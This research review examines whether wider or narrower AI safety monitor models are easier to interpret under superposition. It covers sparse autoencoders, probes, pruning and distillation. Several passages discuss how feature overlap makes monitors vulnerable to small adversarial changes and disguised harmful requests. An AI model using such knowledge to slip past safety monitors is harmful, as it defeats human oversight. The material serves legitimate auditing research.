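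Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks with a width of 30 on 400 equally important features. They reported that doubling the width doubles the number of features the network learns, so the ratio of features to dimensions stays the same. If each input activates the same share of the stored features, the number of active features per dimension (k/m) also stays the same, and the extra width does not reduce the noise.

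That result requires far more features than dimensions, so that there is always another feature worth adding. If there were no more to add, extra width could only separate the features already there. The toy model therefore allows both outcomes, depending on the superposition pressure, or how far the number of features worth representing exceeds the width. The number of features a safety monitor needs depends on the task it was trained for.

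Liu and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite. They examined real language models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model's output layer has a direction for every token in its vocabulary. They found that the average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, so the overlaps themselves fell roughly as 1/√m. They called the data "quite noisy" and didn't fit a line to it.

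The two findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues treated tokens as features. Models in the same family use nearly the same vocabulary whatever their width, so the number of features was essentially fixed in advance, and the measurement cannot show whether wider models also develop more concepts. Tokens are also poor stand-ins for the features an auditor cares about, because a feature such as "asks out of curiosity" cannot be a single token. The researchers also measured only the output layer, while most of a monitor's decision takes place in earlier layers.

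Even a perfect 1/m trend would be weak evidence that training arranged the features carefully, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The trend also wouldn't rule out a growing number of features. Between the second and fourth rows of the table, κ falls from 0.036 to 0.016 but the noise stays the same, because more features are active even though each pair overlaps less.

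In Liu and colleagues' own toy model, the error was roughly proportional to the average number of active features. When the network stored all its features in overlapping directions, the error was also roughly proportional to 1/m, as long as no features were vastly more common than others. Together, these results suggest that the error depends on k/m, the same ratio that sets the noise in the example above. They never increased the number of active features along with the width, but if both proportions hold, increasing the two at the same rate would cancel the gain from the added width.

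They also compared this prediction with the errors that real language models make when predicting text. After allowing for errors that don't depend on model size, they found that the rest fell roughly as 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m. That fits the idea that wider models have less interference. However, wider models in these families generally have more layers too, and a model that had learned more features would also predict text better. An auditor can't tell from a lower prediction error which of these happened.

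Not all features benefit equally from extra width. In Liu and colleagues' toy model of width m, only about m²/2 features could have small overlaps, or about 74,000 at a width of 384. The network packed the rest, which were the rarest, into a smaller region where they overlapped much more. If something similar happens in language models, common concepts may be fairly distinct while rare ones overlap heavily, and an average over all features would hide the difference.

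Overlap also depends on how a network is trained. Liu and colleagues raised or lowered superposition at the same width by changing weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks a network's weights. With strong weight decay, networks stored only the most common features, with little overlap. When the setting was reversed to push each direction towards a length of 1, networks stored nearly all the features, with a lot of overlap and lower errors. Two monitors of the same width could therefore differ considerably in how much their features overlap, and the more accurate one could be harder to interpret.

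### Computing with overlapping features

To decide about the student, a monitor has to combine features as well as store them, for example by checking whether a text contains both the name of a toxic gas and a question about how to release it. Combining features takes much more room than storing them.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can do at least some computation on overlapping features. They trained a layer of 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs, which means turning negative numbers positive. Without sharing, each input needs two neurons, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 inputs. When the inputs were often active, each neuron served a single input. As the inputs became rarer, more neurons served several, until every neuron was highly polysemantic.

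In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that computing n features takes at least on the order of √(n log n) neurons and n log n parameters for a broad class of problems, including checking whether pairs of features are both present. They also described a construction for these pairwise checks that comes close to both limits. Merely representing the features can take as few as about log n neurons.

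These results describe how requirements grow, but they lack the constants needed to calculate a maximum number of features for a 384-wide monitor. They also apply to provably correct calculations, whereas a trained monitor can tolerate some mistakes.

Doubling a network's neurons nearly quadruples the limit on how many features it can compute. Adler and Shavit conclude that a network's parameter count is a good estimate of the number of features it computes. If Meta's 22-million and 86-million monitors both computed as many features as they could, the larger one, with about four times the parameters in its layers, would have nearly four times as many features in only twice as many dimensions, so its features would be more crowded.

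Nobody has shown that either monitor is near its limit, and a monitor that does one task may not need four times as many features. But the calculation shows that a larger monitor could gain features faster than it gains room to separate them.

It's also unclear whether the small experiments show quite what they appear to. *Compressed Computation* (2025) argues that the early toy models mostly tested storage and did largely trivial computation. It adds that because those models had a hidden layer narrower than their input, it's hard to use them to distinguish true computation in superposition from "compressed computation", another way for a network to do more with fewer neurons. An auditor who assumed the wrong one might look for separate overlapping features that the network doesn't have.

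### Measuring overlap in a trained network

In a toy model, researchers can read the overlap directly from W. A real network comes without a list of features, so they must first estimate one. Bereska and colleagues start with the candidate features an SAE finds.

They run many inputs through the SAE and work out each candidate's share of the total activation, pᵢ. They calculate the entropy of these shares, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is high when the shares are even and low when a few candidates dominate. The number of effective features is F = eᴴ. Four candidates with equal shares count as four effective features, but if one has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, the four count as about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and any value above 1 means the layer holds more effective features than it has neurons.

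To check the method, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks that each compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. The SAE-based measure had a correlation of 0.94 with one calculated from the networks' weights. The method can therefore recover differences in overlap without access to the weights, at least when the network is tiny and built to fit the theory.

They also applied it to Pythia-70M, a general language model with 70 million parameters, which is about the size of a compact monitor. The number of effective features peaked in an early layer, then fell and rose again. For that early layer, the paper reports 5,600 effective features in the text but 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons, in a figure caption. Either number implies heavy superposition. The disagreement matters less because Bereska and colleagues recommend the measure mainly for comparing networks and don't treat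 its absolute values as reliable.

The absolute feature counts depend partly on the SAE. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues note in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) that a larger SAE often splits one candidate feature into several. A "scientist" feature might become separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, even though the network hasn't changed. When Bereska and colleagues enlarged the SAE for a small test network, the count levelled off if they penalised activation strongly enough, but kept rising if the penalty was weak.

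For safety monitors, the weighting is a bigger problem, because rarely active features contribute very little to F. If "describes releasing a gas indoors" appears in one text in 100,000, it will barely affect F, even if it decides the verdict whenever it appears. A monitor could therefore score well on overlap while the features for its most serious concepts overlapped heavily. Measuring overlap separately on harmful texts would be a sensible precaution.

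With that change, researchers could use the method to compare two widths of the same monitor and see whether the number of effective features stays the same or grows in proportion to the width.

Any such measurement assumes that the SAE has found features the network uses. An SAE returns candidate features for whatever activations it is trained on, so its output alone doesn't prove that the network stores features in superposition. Greenspan and colleagues describe the hypothesis behind SAEs as one that researchers verified in a toy setting and then scaled up into a practical tool.

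For large models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues pointed to similarities between their toy networks and real ones, such as layers that contain both clean and polysemantic neurons, but wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Liu and colleagues are more confident that language models are in strong superposition. Simple arithmetic supports this for the output layer, since 50,000 token directions can't all be perpendicular in a few thousand dimensions. It is still unknown whether models store their internal concepts in the same way.

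### Overlap and small changes to the input

Overlap may also make a monitor easier to fool. Superposition lets many other features slightly affect the reading for a feature, which would otherwise depend on that feature alone. An attacker can change many of these other features by a small amount so that their effects add up.

Elhage and colleagues tested this on their toy networks with attacks of up to a tenth of the average input's size. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition, because there are other good explanations.

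If overlap causes the vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce the overlap. Elhage and colleagues tested this briefly and found that it did, but removing superposition entirely took attacks as large as 80% of the input. Elimadi (2026) proposes an explanation in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* In toy networks with 100 features and a width of 20, training against attacks caused the networks to drop features, which left fewer to overlap. When 30 features carried a strong signal and 70 a weak one, the networks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at each of the four sparsity levels tested.

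The result is clean largely because of how Elimadi set up the test. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones. At the highest sparsity tested, about three strong features were active at a time, so an attack a tenth of the input's size came to nearly 1, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2. The attacks could swamp the weak features completely, so the obvious response was to drop those features. Features in a real monitor probably don't divide so neatly into strong and weak.

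Bereska and colleagues found that training image classifiers against attacks sometimes increased the number of effective features even as it made the networks more robust, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that superposition is simply what makes networks vulnerable. Whether the number rose or fell depended on the network's capacity relative to the demands of its task. Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features whether they sorted images into two classes or ten, while networks with 512 units gained them. Across the experiments, the number of features as much as doubled on the easiest tasks and fell by up to 60% on the hardest.

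Developers often train monitors on disguised harmful requests to make the monitors harder to evade. If monitors behave like these image classifiers, that training would leave a narrow monitor with fewer features and a wide one with more. The narrow monitor might become easier to interpret, but possibly because it had lost the weak cues that distinguish a student from a poisoner. The comparison is loose, however, because the attacks on the toy networks adjusted internal numbers one at a time, which an attacker who rewrites a request can't do.

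## What happens when researchers interpret small and large models?

Several groups have compared how easy small and large networks are to interpret, and reached different conclusions. Most of the comparisons date from 2023 and look at single neurons, while the newer ones use SAEs. All concern general language models or image classifiers rather than safety monitors.

### Sparse probes in seven sizes of one model

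In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To learn how many neurons it takes to detect a feature, they trained sparse probes, which can read at most k neurons in a layer, and lowered k from 256 to 1. If a probe can recognise French from one neuron, an auditor can point to that neuron, but if the probe needs 50, the auditor learns little from any single one.

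The researchers tested over 100 features in ten groups, including the programming language of a file, the part of speech of a word and the occupation of a named person. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent the same feature. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew, but those of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some of the simplest features of the text, the smallest models seemed to have the most concentrated representations.

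Gurnee and colleagues suggest two reasons. Models may learn features roughly in order of usefulness, so even a small model represents parts of speech, while only a larger one has a neuron for a fact about a person. Larger models may also split features. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting. A probe for "all capitals" then needs several neurons, so the larger model looks harder to interpret even though each neuron has a more specific meaning.

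If a monitor's features split in this way, "mentions a poison" might become two features, "poison in a question about cleaning" and "poison in a threat". An auditor would have more features to read, but they would more closely match the distinction that matters for the student's question about bleach.

When Gurnee and colleagues set a single French neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model, its prediction error on French text rose by 8%. Doing the same in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised the error by only 0.2%. The smaller model has about 12,000 MLP neurons and the larger one about 524,000, so the effect shrank roughly in proportion to each neuron's share of the network. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a short explanation can account for more of a small model's behavior. In the large model, other neurons presumably carry much of the same information, and an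 auditor would have to find them too.

A probe may need several neurons even when features don't overlap. For example, a model could represent "living female soccer player" with three neurons, each dedicated to one part of the description. Gurnee and colleagues found convincing overlap for compound words, however. Three neurons in one early layer each responded to many unrelated phrases, but adding their activations together picked out "social security" almost perfectly. The team also inferred from the models' weights that the first quarter of the layers uses much more superposition than the rest. Some neurons in the middle layers appeared to respond to only one context, such as French. A comparison between two model sizes could therefore depend on which layers the researchers chose.

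### Explanations written by another model

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated describing neurons. They gave GPT-4 the texts that activated a neuron most strongly and asked for a short explanation. A model then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. The score was usually the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 was a perfect match and 0 meant the explanation didn't help predict the activations.

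Researchers explained all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Most of the explanations scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000, or about one in 300, reached 0.8. The researchers also tested models of different sizes and found that explanations scored lower for larger models. In *Automated Interpretability*, their seminar notes on the work, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write that the scores "plummet" as the model grows.

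OpenAI suggested that this may be because later layers are harder to explain. Larger models usually have more layers, so their average score could fall even if each layer were as readable as the layer at the same depth in a smaller model. Separating the effect of size from that of depth would require comparing scores at matching depths. If depth is the cause, the result has little bearing on two monitors with the same number of layers, such as Meta's.

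The scores also depend on using neurons as the units to explain. Bills and colleagues searched one layer of GPT-2 XL for directions that GPT-4 could describe well, adjusting each direction to raise its score. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in the same layer. A layer's neurons can thus be hard to describe even when other directions in it are easy to describe, as one would expect from superposition. But the search favoured directions that were easy to describe, and the model may not use them.

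OpenAI reported that more capable models wrote better explanations, but that people still did better than GPT-4. Some of the decline with size may therefore have come from GPT-4's limits as an explainer in 2023, especially if larger models have subtler neurons.

Even high-scoring explanations can be wrong about causes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy".

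### A tiny model of children's stories

*TinyStories* (2023) makes the most direct claim that small models have clearer neurons. It trained very small language models on simple children's stories, then ran 20 stories, about 8,000 tokens, through a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64 to see which words activated its neurons most. One neuron responded to pronouns that were the subject of a sentence, another to actions and a third to adjectives. A fourth seemed to detect the first mention of the main character. Neither of the two neurons it examined in GPT-2 XL had an apparent role.

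Six neurons are a very small sample, and the researchers picked the fourth neuron because it had the largest activation in the small model. They called the evidence preliminary. The comparison was also uneven. GPT-2 XL learned from web pages, so a neuron for legal language or computer code would have had nothing clear to respond to in children's stories. The small model's neurons came from its later layers, while GPT-2 XL's came from about a quarter of the way through its 48 layers, close to where Gurnee and colleagues found the most overlap in Pythia.

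Looking only at the strongest activations can also make a neuron seem easier to interpret than it is. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model that responds to a huge variety of unrelated phrases, most of which a researcher would miss by reading only its top 20 examples. The neurons that seem clear in the story model could also respond to more than their top examples show.

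That model also performed poorly. It got none of the factual prompts right, and when a child in a story asked whether cows can fly, it wrote her mother's answer as "Yes, let's go!" A safety monitor might have equally readable neurons for pronouns and adjectives, but they wouldn't help anyone decide whether a question about toxic gas is dangerous.

### People judging image classifiers

The biggest experiments with human judges used image classifiers. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) started from the idea that larger networks might be easier to interpret because they have less need to store features in superposition. They tested nine models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters.

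Participants saw nine images that strongly activated one unit of a network and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. With natural images, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and neither a larger model nor a larger training set helped. One of the nine models was a widened ResNet-50, and the extra width made little or no difference.

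The smallest and oldest model, GoogLeNet, did better than the newest ones. GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, is the network that Olah found easier to interpret than AlexNet. Zimmermann and colleagues note that researchers had developed the method for generating synthetic images mainly on GoogLeNet, which could have given it an advantage in that part of the experiment. They first made the task as easy as possible by using the images that activated each unit most and least. When they used less extreme images, people did much worse, so the 80% overstates how well people understood the units.

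*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) later found a bigger problem with the task. The study repeated it for two of the models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range. These contained almost no information about the unit, so people should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer called ViT-B/32, apparently by working out what the unit did not respond to. ResNet-50 had originally scored higher, at 83% to the transformer's 80%, but the transformer's score was further above its baseline, by about 27 points compared with 23. Differences of a few points between the nine models therefore mean little, and a small effect of size could have gone unnoticed.

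Colin and colleagues then ran their own experiment on six vision transformers, using SAE features instead of neurons. They analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 people. Some participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to be active, and others described the feature in words.

Two of the six models, ViT-S and ViT-B, make an unusually good comparison because both have 12 layers and learned from labelled images, but ViT-S has a width of 384 and ViT-B 768. The bases of Meta's two monitors happen to have the same widths and number of layers. People located the wider model's features more accurately, scoring 86 against 80.3 on a scale where 50 is chance. Their descriptions of those features also agreed slightly more with one another (0.519 against 0.493). But the descriptions matched the images about equally well for both models (0.273 against 0.274).

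Doubling the width may therefore have made the features a little clearer, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models. The type of training seems to have mattered more. The other four models are as wide as ViT-B but learned without ordinary class labels, and all four scored below the narrower ViT-S on all three measures. Colin and colleagues also found no correlation between how interpretable a model was and how well it performed, although six models are too few to rule one out. Two monitors of the same width but trained differently could easily differ more in interpretability than two of different widths.

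### Sparse autoencoders across one model family

Researchers can now make similar comparisons in language models without training every SAE themselves. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related tools that Google released for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for seven Qwen models.

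So far, researchers have mostly used several model sizes to check that a finding about SAEs holds in general. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether feature labels still fit when a text is translated, written in another script or reworded. The main pattern was the same in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines SAE instability in all five Gemma 3 sizes, and *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses eight models from several families, mainly to compare SAE designs. These studies weren't meant to establish which model size is easiest to interpret.

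To rank model sizes, researchers must decide how many candidate features to give each SAE. The study of labels used 16,384 for every model, which is about 14 per dimension in the 1-billion model (width 1,152) but only 3 per dimension in the 27-billion model (width 5,376). If the larger model has more features, its SAE must either leave many out or combine them, and the labels could look vague for that reason alone.

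Increasing the number of candidates with width creates a different bias, because the larger model then has more candidates to name whether or not it has more concepts. *Qwen-Scope*, for example, uses 16 candidates per dimension for its standard models, which gives about 32,000 at a width of 2,048 and 80,000 at 5,120. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that the number of features rises with model size from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. However, its SAEs also allow more features to be active at once in wider models, so the settings may explain part of the increase. The result also doesn't show whether extra width separates old features or makes room for new ones.

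SAE quality is also hard to compare across models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how much of the variation in a model's activations an SAE fails to reproduce. In a middle layer of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, one SAE missed 12% of the variation across all tokens, but 27% when the calculation included only tokens with content. Restricting the calculation this way roughly doubled the error in two of the three layers tested and raised it by about a third in the other. The error rises because a few special tokens have enormous activations that dominate the total, so an SAE that reproduces them well gets a good score even if it reproduces the other tokens poorly. If this effect also varies between model sizes, the usual score could make one model's SAE look better when it misses more of the text.

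### How far the scores can be trusted

Researchers often score SAE features much as Bills and colleagues scored neurons. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) checked whether such scores stay the same when only the details of the test change. They varied the collection of texts, the random sample of examples, the model writing the explanation and the explanation's wording. They tested about 250 features in each of two general language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using four scoring methods. For every method and both models, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did.

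One of the four methods was simulation, the scoring method Bills and colleagues used. Van der Ben and colleagues measured its reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 would mean each feature always kept its score. When they drew a new sample of examples from the same texts, reliability was about zero for both models (−0.02 and −0.05), so a feature that seemed clear on one sample was no more likely than any other to seem clear on the next.

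Detection, where a model judges whether a whole passage activates a feature, was the most stable method overall. Its reliability was 0.75 for Pythia and 0.85 for Apertus when the researchers changed the explainer, but only 0.18 and 0.07 when they drew a new sample of examples. An auditor who used either method to pick the ten clearest features in a monitor might get a largely different ten after repeating the process with new examples.

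Average scores, which comparisons between sizes usually rely on, were steadier, but the average simulation score for Pythia-160M still ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the collection of texts. If a small model scored 0.65 in one paper and a large model scored 0.55 in another, the gap could come entirely from the texts. Bills and colleagues compared sizes within one project, so their result is less exposed to this problem. However, a comparison can be unfair even when it uses the same texts, as the one between the story model and GPT-2 XL shows.

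Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether scores are consistent, not whether they reflect what people understand. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared automated scores with human ones, using SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a general language model with 135 million parameters, about the size of a compact monitor. A judge saw five short passages, four of which activated a feature, and had to find the one that didn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

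The researchers served as the human judges and averaged 65% on 56 features. A third of the features scored above 80% and about one in seven below 30%. Researchers can therefore extract many readable features from a network this small, though Paulo and Belrose didn't run the same test on a larger one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.84. Llama 3.1 8B found the odd passage only 27% of the time, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.64. Someone who relied on Llama would have concluded that most of these features were close to meaningless.

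A weak judge could also distort a comparison between model sizes. If larger models have finer concepts, recognising them probably takes a better judge, and a weak one would miss them and score the larger model too low.

### Why the results conflict

The comparisons measured different things, and nearly all of them changed more than width.

| Comparison | What researchers examined | How larger models looked | What changed besides width |
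|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | How few neurons identify a feature | Clearer on average, but not for every feature | Depth |
| Bills and colleagues | How well a sentence predicts a neuron | Less clear | Depth |
| *TinyStories* | Six neurons in two models | Less clear | Depth, training data and position of the layer |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | How well people predict a unit | No clearer | Architecture, depth and sometimes training data |
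| Colin and colleagues (ViT-S and ViT-B) | How well people locate and describe SAE features | Slightly clearer or the same | Size of the SAE and probably accuracy |

Some of these results are compatible. If a large model splits "all capitals" into several neurons, each new neuron may be easier to describe, but more of them are needed to identify capitals. This would improve the first measure and worsen the second. A larger model could also have neurons that are harder to explain but SAE features that are easier to recognise, because features needn't line up with neurons.

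Depth is a particular problem because developers usually increase width and depth together. Extra width should reduce interference if the features stay the same, but extra layers give the model more steps to build complicated concepts. If the two effects cancel, a study would find no difference between sizes even though width had helped. None of the studies in the table measured interference directly, so they can't show whether this happened.

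### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would compare monitors that do the same task equally well and differ only in width, with the same number of layers, training texts and training settings. Those settings include weight decay, which Liu and colleagues found can change the amount of overlap at a fixed width. Researchers should also train several copies at each width from different random starting points, so that they don't mistake random variation between training runs for an effect of width.

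It is hard to match a wide and a narrow monitor for accuracy. If the wider one is more accurate, researchers could stop its training early, but its features might then be less orderly. It would be better to choose a task where extra width no longer improves the verdicts. Even then, two monitors with the same overall score can make different mistakes, so researchers should compare their explanations on texts where the verdicts agree. They would also need to check that the agreement isn't limited to easy cases, since two monitors might both allow a soup recipe but disagree about most chemistry questions.

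To avoid favouring one width, the researchers could train two sets of SAEs, one with the same number of candidate features for both monitors and one with the same number per dimension. A conclusion that held in both sets would be more convincing. The effective-feature count from Bereska and colleagues, measured separately on harmful texts, could show whether the wider monitor had learned more features.

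People would then judge the features without knowing which monitor each came from. Colin and colleagues found in a pilot that testing more features gives more stable results than repeating trials on the same ones. If scores typically varied by about 25 points between features, which is a guess, the study would need roughly 400 features per width to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

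For an auditor, though, the deciding measurement should be whether people can predict the monitor's verdicts. Participants would name the features behind a verdict and predict what would happen without them. The researchers would then remove those features and rerun the monitor. If a participant attributed the blocked bleach question to "asks for a quantity", removing that feature should lower the score by about as much as they predicted. A control group that saw only the text and the verdict would show how much the features had helped.

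If people predicted the wider monitor's verdicts better and both monitors had about the same number of features, the most likely reason would be that the extra width had separated the features. If the wider monitor had many more features and people did no better, the extra width would probably have added new concepts. People might also predict the narrow monitor's verdicts better, despite its greater overlap, if each of its features had a larger effect on the verdict, as the French neuron did in the smallest Pythia model.

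The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard would be a practical place to start. They are actual monitors, and both have 36 layers, with widths of 2,560 and 4,096. The two scored about the same in *BraveGuard*, though researchers would have to recheck this on ordinary prompts. *Qwen-Scope* includes SAEs for the 8-billion base model but not for the 4-billion one. Researchers would probably need to train new SAEs for both monitors anyway, because learning to judge safety may have changed their features.

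## Does training for one narrow task reduce the overlap?

The best reply to the superposition objection is that a monitor has only one narrow task. If judging safety takes only a few hundred features, they need not overlap even in a model with a width of 384. Whether this reply works depends on how many features the task requires and how many the monitor keeps from the general model it usually starts as.

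### What a safety judgement requires

There are many kinds of harm. *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues, 2024) took its harmful prompts from SALAD, a public collection that sorts them into 6, 16 or 65 categories, depending on the level of detail.

A monitor also has to judge intent and recognise fiction, as the questions about bleach and *Hitman* show. It has to handle negation, since "How do I avoid making chlorine gas?" differs from a dangerous question mainly by the word "avoid". It has to distinguish quoting a threat from making one, as when someone pastes in a threat and asks whether to call the police. It also needs to understand requests in other languages, such as Thai, and take account of the previous message, without which a request can look harmless.

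Adding intent, negation, quotation, fiction, language and context to the 65 categories makes 71 features. Even the smallest monitors could represent each one in its own dimension and have over 300 dimensions left.

But a monitor has to recognise each of these from words. To spot a question about chemical weapons, it has to recognise the names of substances, their ingredients, slang and common misspellings. If each of the 65 categories took 100 such clues (an invented figure), the monitor would need 6,500 features, and more if the clues differed between languages. Training for a narrow task could therefore leave few features in the last layer while the early layers stay crowded with features for these clues. Gurnee and colleagues found the most overlap in the early layers of general language models.

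### What a monitor inherits from a general model

Developers could avoid inheriting anything by training a monitor from scratch on safety data alone, but a narrow task can be hard to learn by itself. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) shows this with toy networks trained to detect whether a set of bits contained an odd number of ones. When the training data included four easy versions of the task, with four bits each, 27 of 40 networks also learned the hard version, with all 16 bits. When the data included only the hard version, none of the 40 learned it, even after two billion examples. The researchers call the task contrived, but a monitor might likewise need broad language training before it can tell a quoted threat from a real one.

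A monitor built from a general model starts with all of that model's features. Fine-tuning, or further training on the new task, changes the weights to improve the monitor's verdicts on the training texts. A feature for rhyme hardly affects those verdicts, so fine-tuning may leave it mostly unchanged. The narrow task makes fewer features worth representing, which reduces the pressure toward superposition, but the old features can remain and overlap with the useful ones.

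Pruning, which deletes weights, neurons or whole layers, may not fully remove skills that a narrow task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues trained toy networks on two separate skills, then deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the first. They could often still recover part of the second skill, although how entangled the two were depended on the network's random starting point. But after extra training on the first skill with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, they couldn't recover the second skill at all.

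They also pruned Llama 3.2 1B, a general language model, to specialise it in Python code. After some retraining, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed to matter least for Python. The model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons, or at least none that this fairly simple method could find. The researchers didn't test what else the pruned model could do.

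In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) set individual weights to zero in three general models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. This didn't change the models' width, so the features had as many dimensions as before. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) examines when an auditor can validly keep using an SAE trained on the original model. In Gemma 3 1B, Borobia and colleagues removed half the weights with the gentler of their two methods. An existing SAE then failed to reproduce 2.4% of the variation in the activations, compared with 1.1% before, and they concluded that it was still usable. But the pruned model could no longer predict text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, had risen from 64 to about 34,000. Close reproduction of a model's activations may therefore be weak evidence that an SAE's old feature names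 still explain what the model does.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to copy the outputs of a larger "teacher", and Lee and colleagues cite Llama Guard as an example of a monitor that developers shrank this way. A student can match the teacher's outputs while using different internal mechanisms. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, which has half as many layers, and reports that a complex circuit (a group of components that work together on one task) didn't survive the loss of the later layers. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) also found that distillation restructured the student's circuits and changed how robust they were. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) did align students' mechanisms with their teachers', but it added a training objective to do so.

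An auditor who has explained an 8-billion-parameter monitor therefore can't assume that the explanation applies to its 1-billion-parameter student. All three studies concern general language models, though, and DistilGPT-2 is as wide as GPT-2. The studies show that distillation can change a model's method, but not whether it increases overlap.

### How easily a small model separates safe from unsafe

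Small models' activations make it easy to tell safe texts from unsafe ones. Sawtell and colleagues cut off the later layers of several models and trained a linear classifier on the output of the last remaining layer. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a general model with a width of 896, the classifier had 897 parameters. It reached an F1 score of 0.95 out of 1 with 5 of the model's 24 layers, the same score as with all 24. With 12 layers and 15 training examples, it scored 0.87, compared with 0.82 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

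The method also worked for detecting attempts to override a model's instructions. ProtectAI's DeBERTa-based detector scored 0.73, while a classifier trained on its activations scored 0.98. The smallest Qwen model also scored 0.98, and the versions with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did about as well or slightly better.

These scores may overstate the models' ability. In the test of harmful content, the unsafe texts came from SALAD and the safe ones from a collection of real chatbot conversations, so a classifier could have learned to tell the two collections apart by style. In the other test, a single layer of Qwen was enough to score 0.96, which suggests that the classes could largely be told apart by their wording.

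Naming the type of harm was harder, and the largest model did it best. The table gives each model's best score among its reported layers.

| What the classifier had to decide | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (width 896) | Llama Guard 3 1B (width 2,048) | Llama Guard 3 8B (width 4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Safe or one of 6 harms | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Safe or one of 16 harms | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
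| Safe or one of 65 harms | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

We would expect a pattern like this if narrow models had to make finer categories overlap, but the gap doesn't keep growing as the categories get finer, and the 1-billion-parameter guard does no better overall than a general model less than half as wide. With 65 categories, the classifiers had only about 25 training examples per category, so a shortage of data could explain much of the drop.

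Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, tested more topics. They looked for the layer where a single direction best separated safe from unsafe prompts, then trained a linear classifier there on 500 examples. BERT-base, an encoder with 110 million parameters, scored 0.95 on finance, close to the 0.99 for Llama 3.2 3B. The gap was much wider on prompts about computer code, where BERT scored 0.73 and Llama 0.97. BERT's training data came from books and Wikipedia, so it may simply have learned little about code.

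Both models did poorly on hate speech that avoids openly hateful words. BERT-base scored 0.70 and Llama 0.75, and Ermellino and colleagues concluded that a single direction does not fully capture subtle harm. They also fitted a new direction for each domain and each language, so even the good results don't show that a model has one direction for harm in general.

### What feeds the direction

A linear classifier can calculate its score simply and still base its decision on many features. If a vector is the sum of its active features, each feature adds its strength multiplied by how far its direction points along the classifier's. Suppose the monitor blocks any score above 0.5, and the bleach question gets 0.40 from "toxic gas", 0.15 from "asks for a quantity" and −0.10 from "school subject". These add up to 0.45, but if forty other features add a total of 0.17 through slight overlaps with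 the classifier's direction, the score is 0.62 and the monitor blocks the question. An auditor who considered only the three largest contributions would wrongly predict that the monitor allows it.

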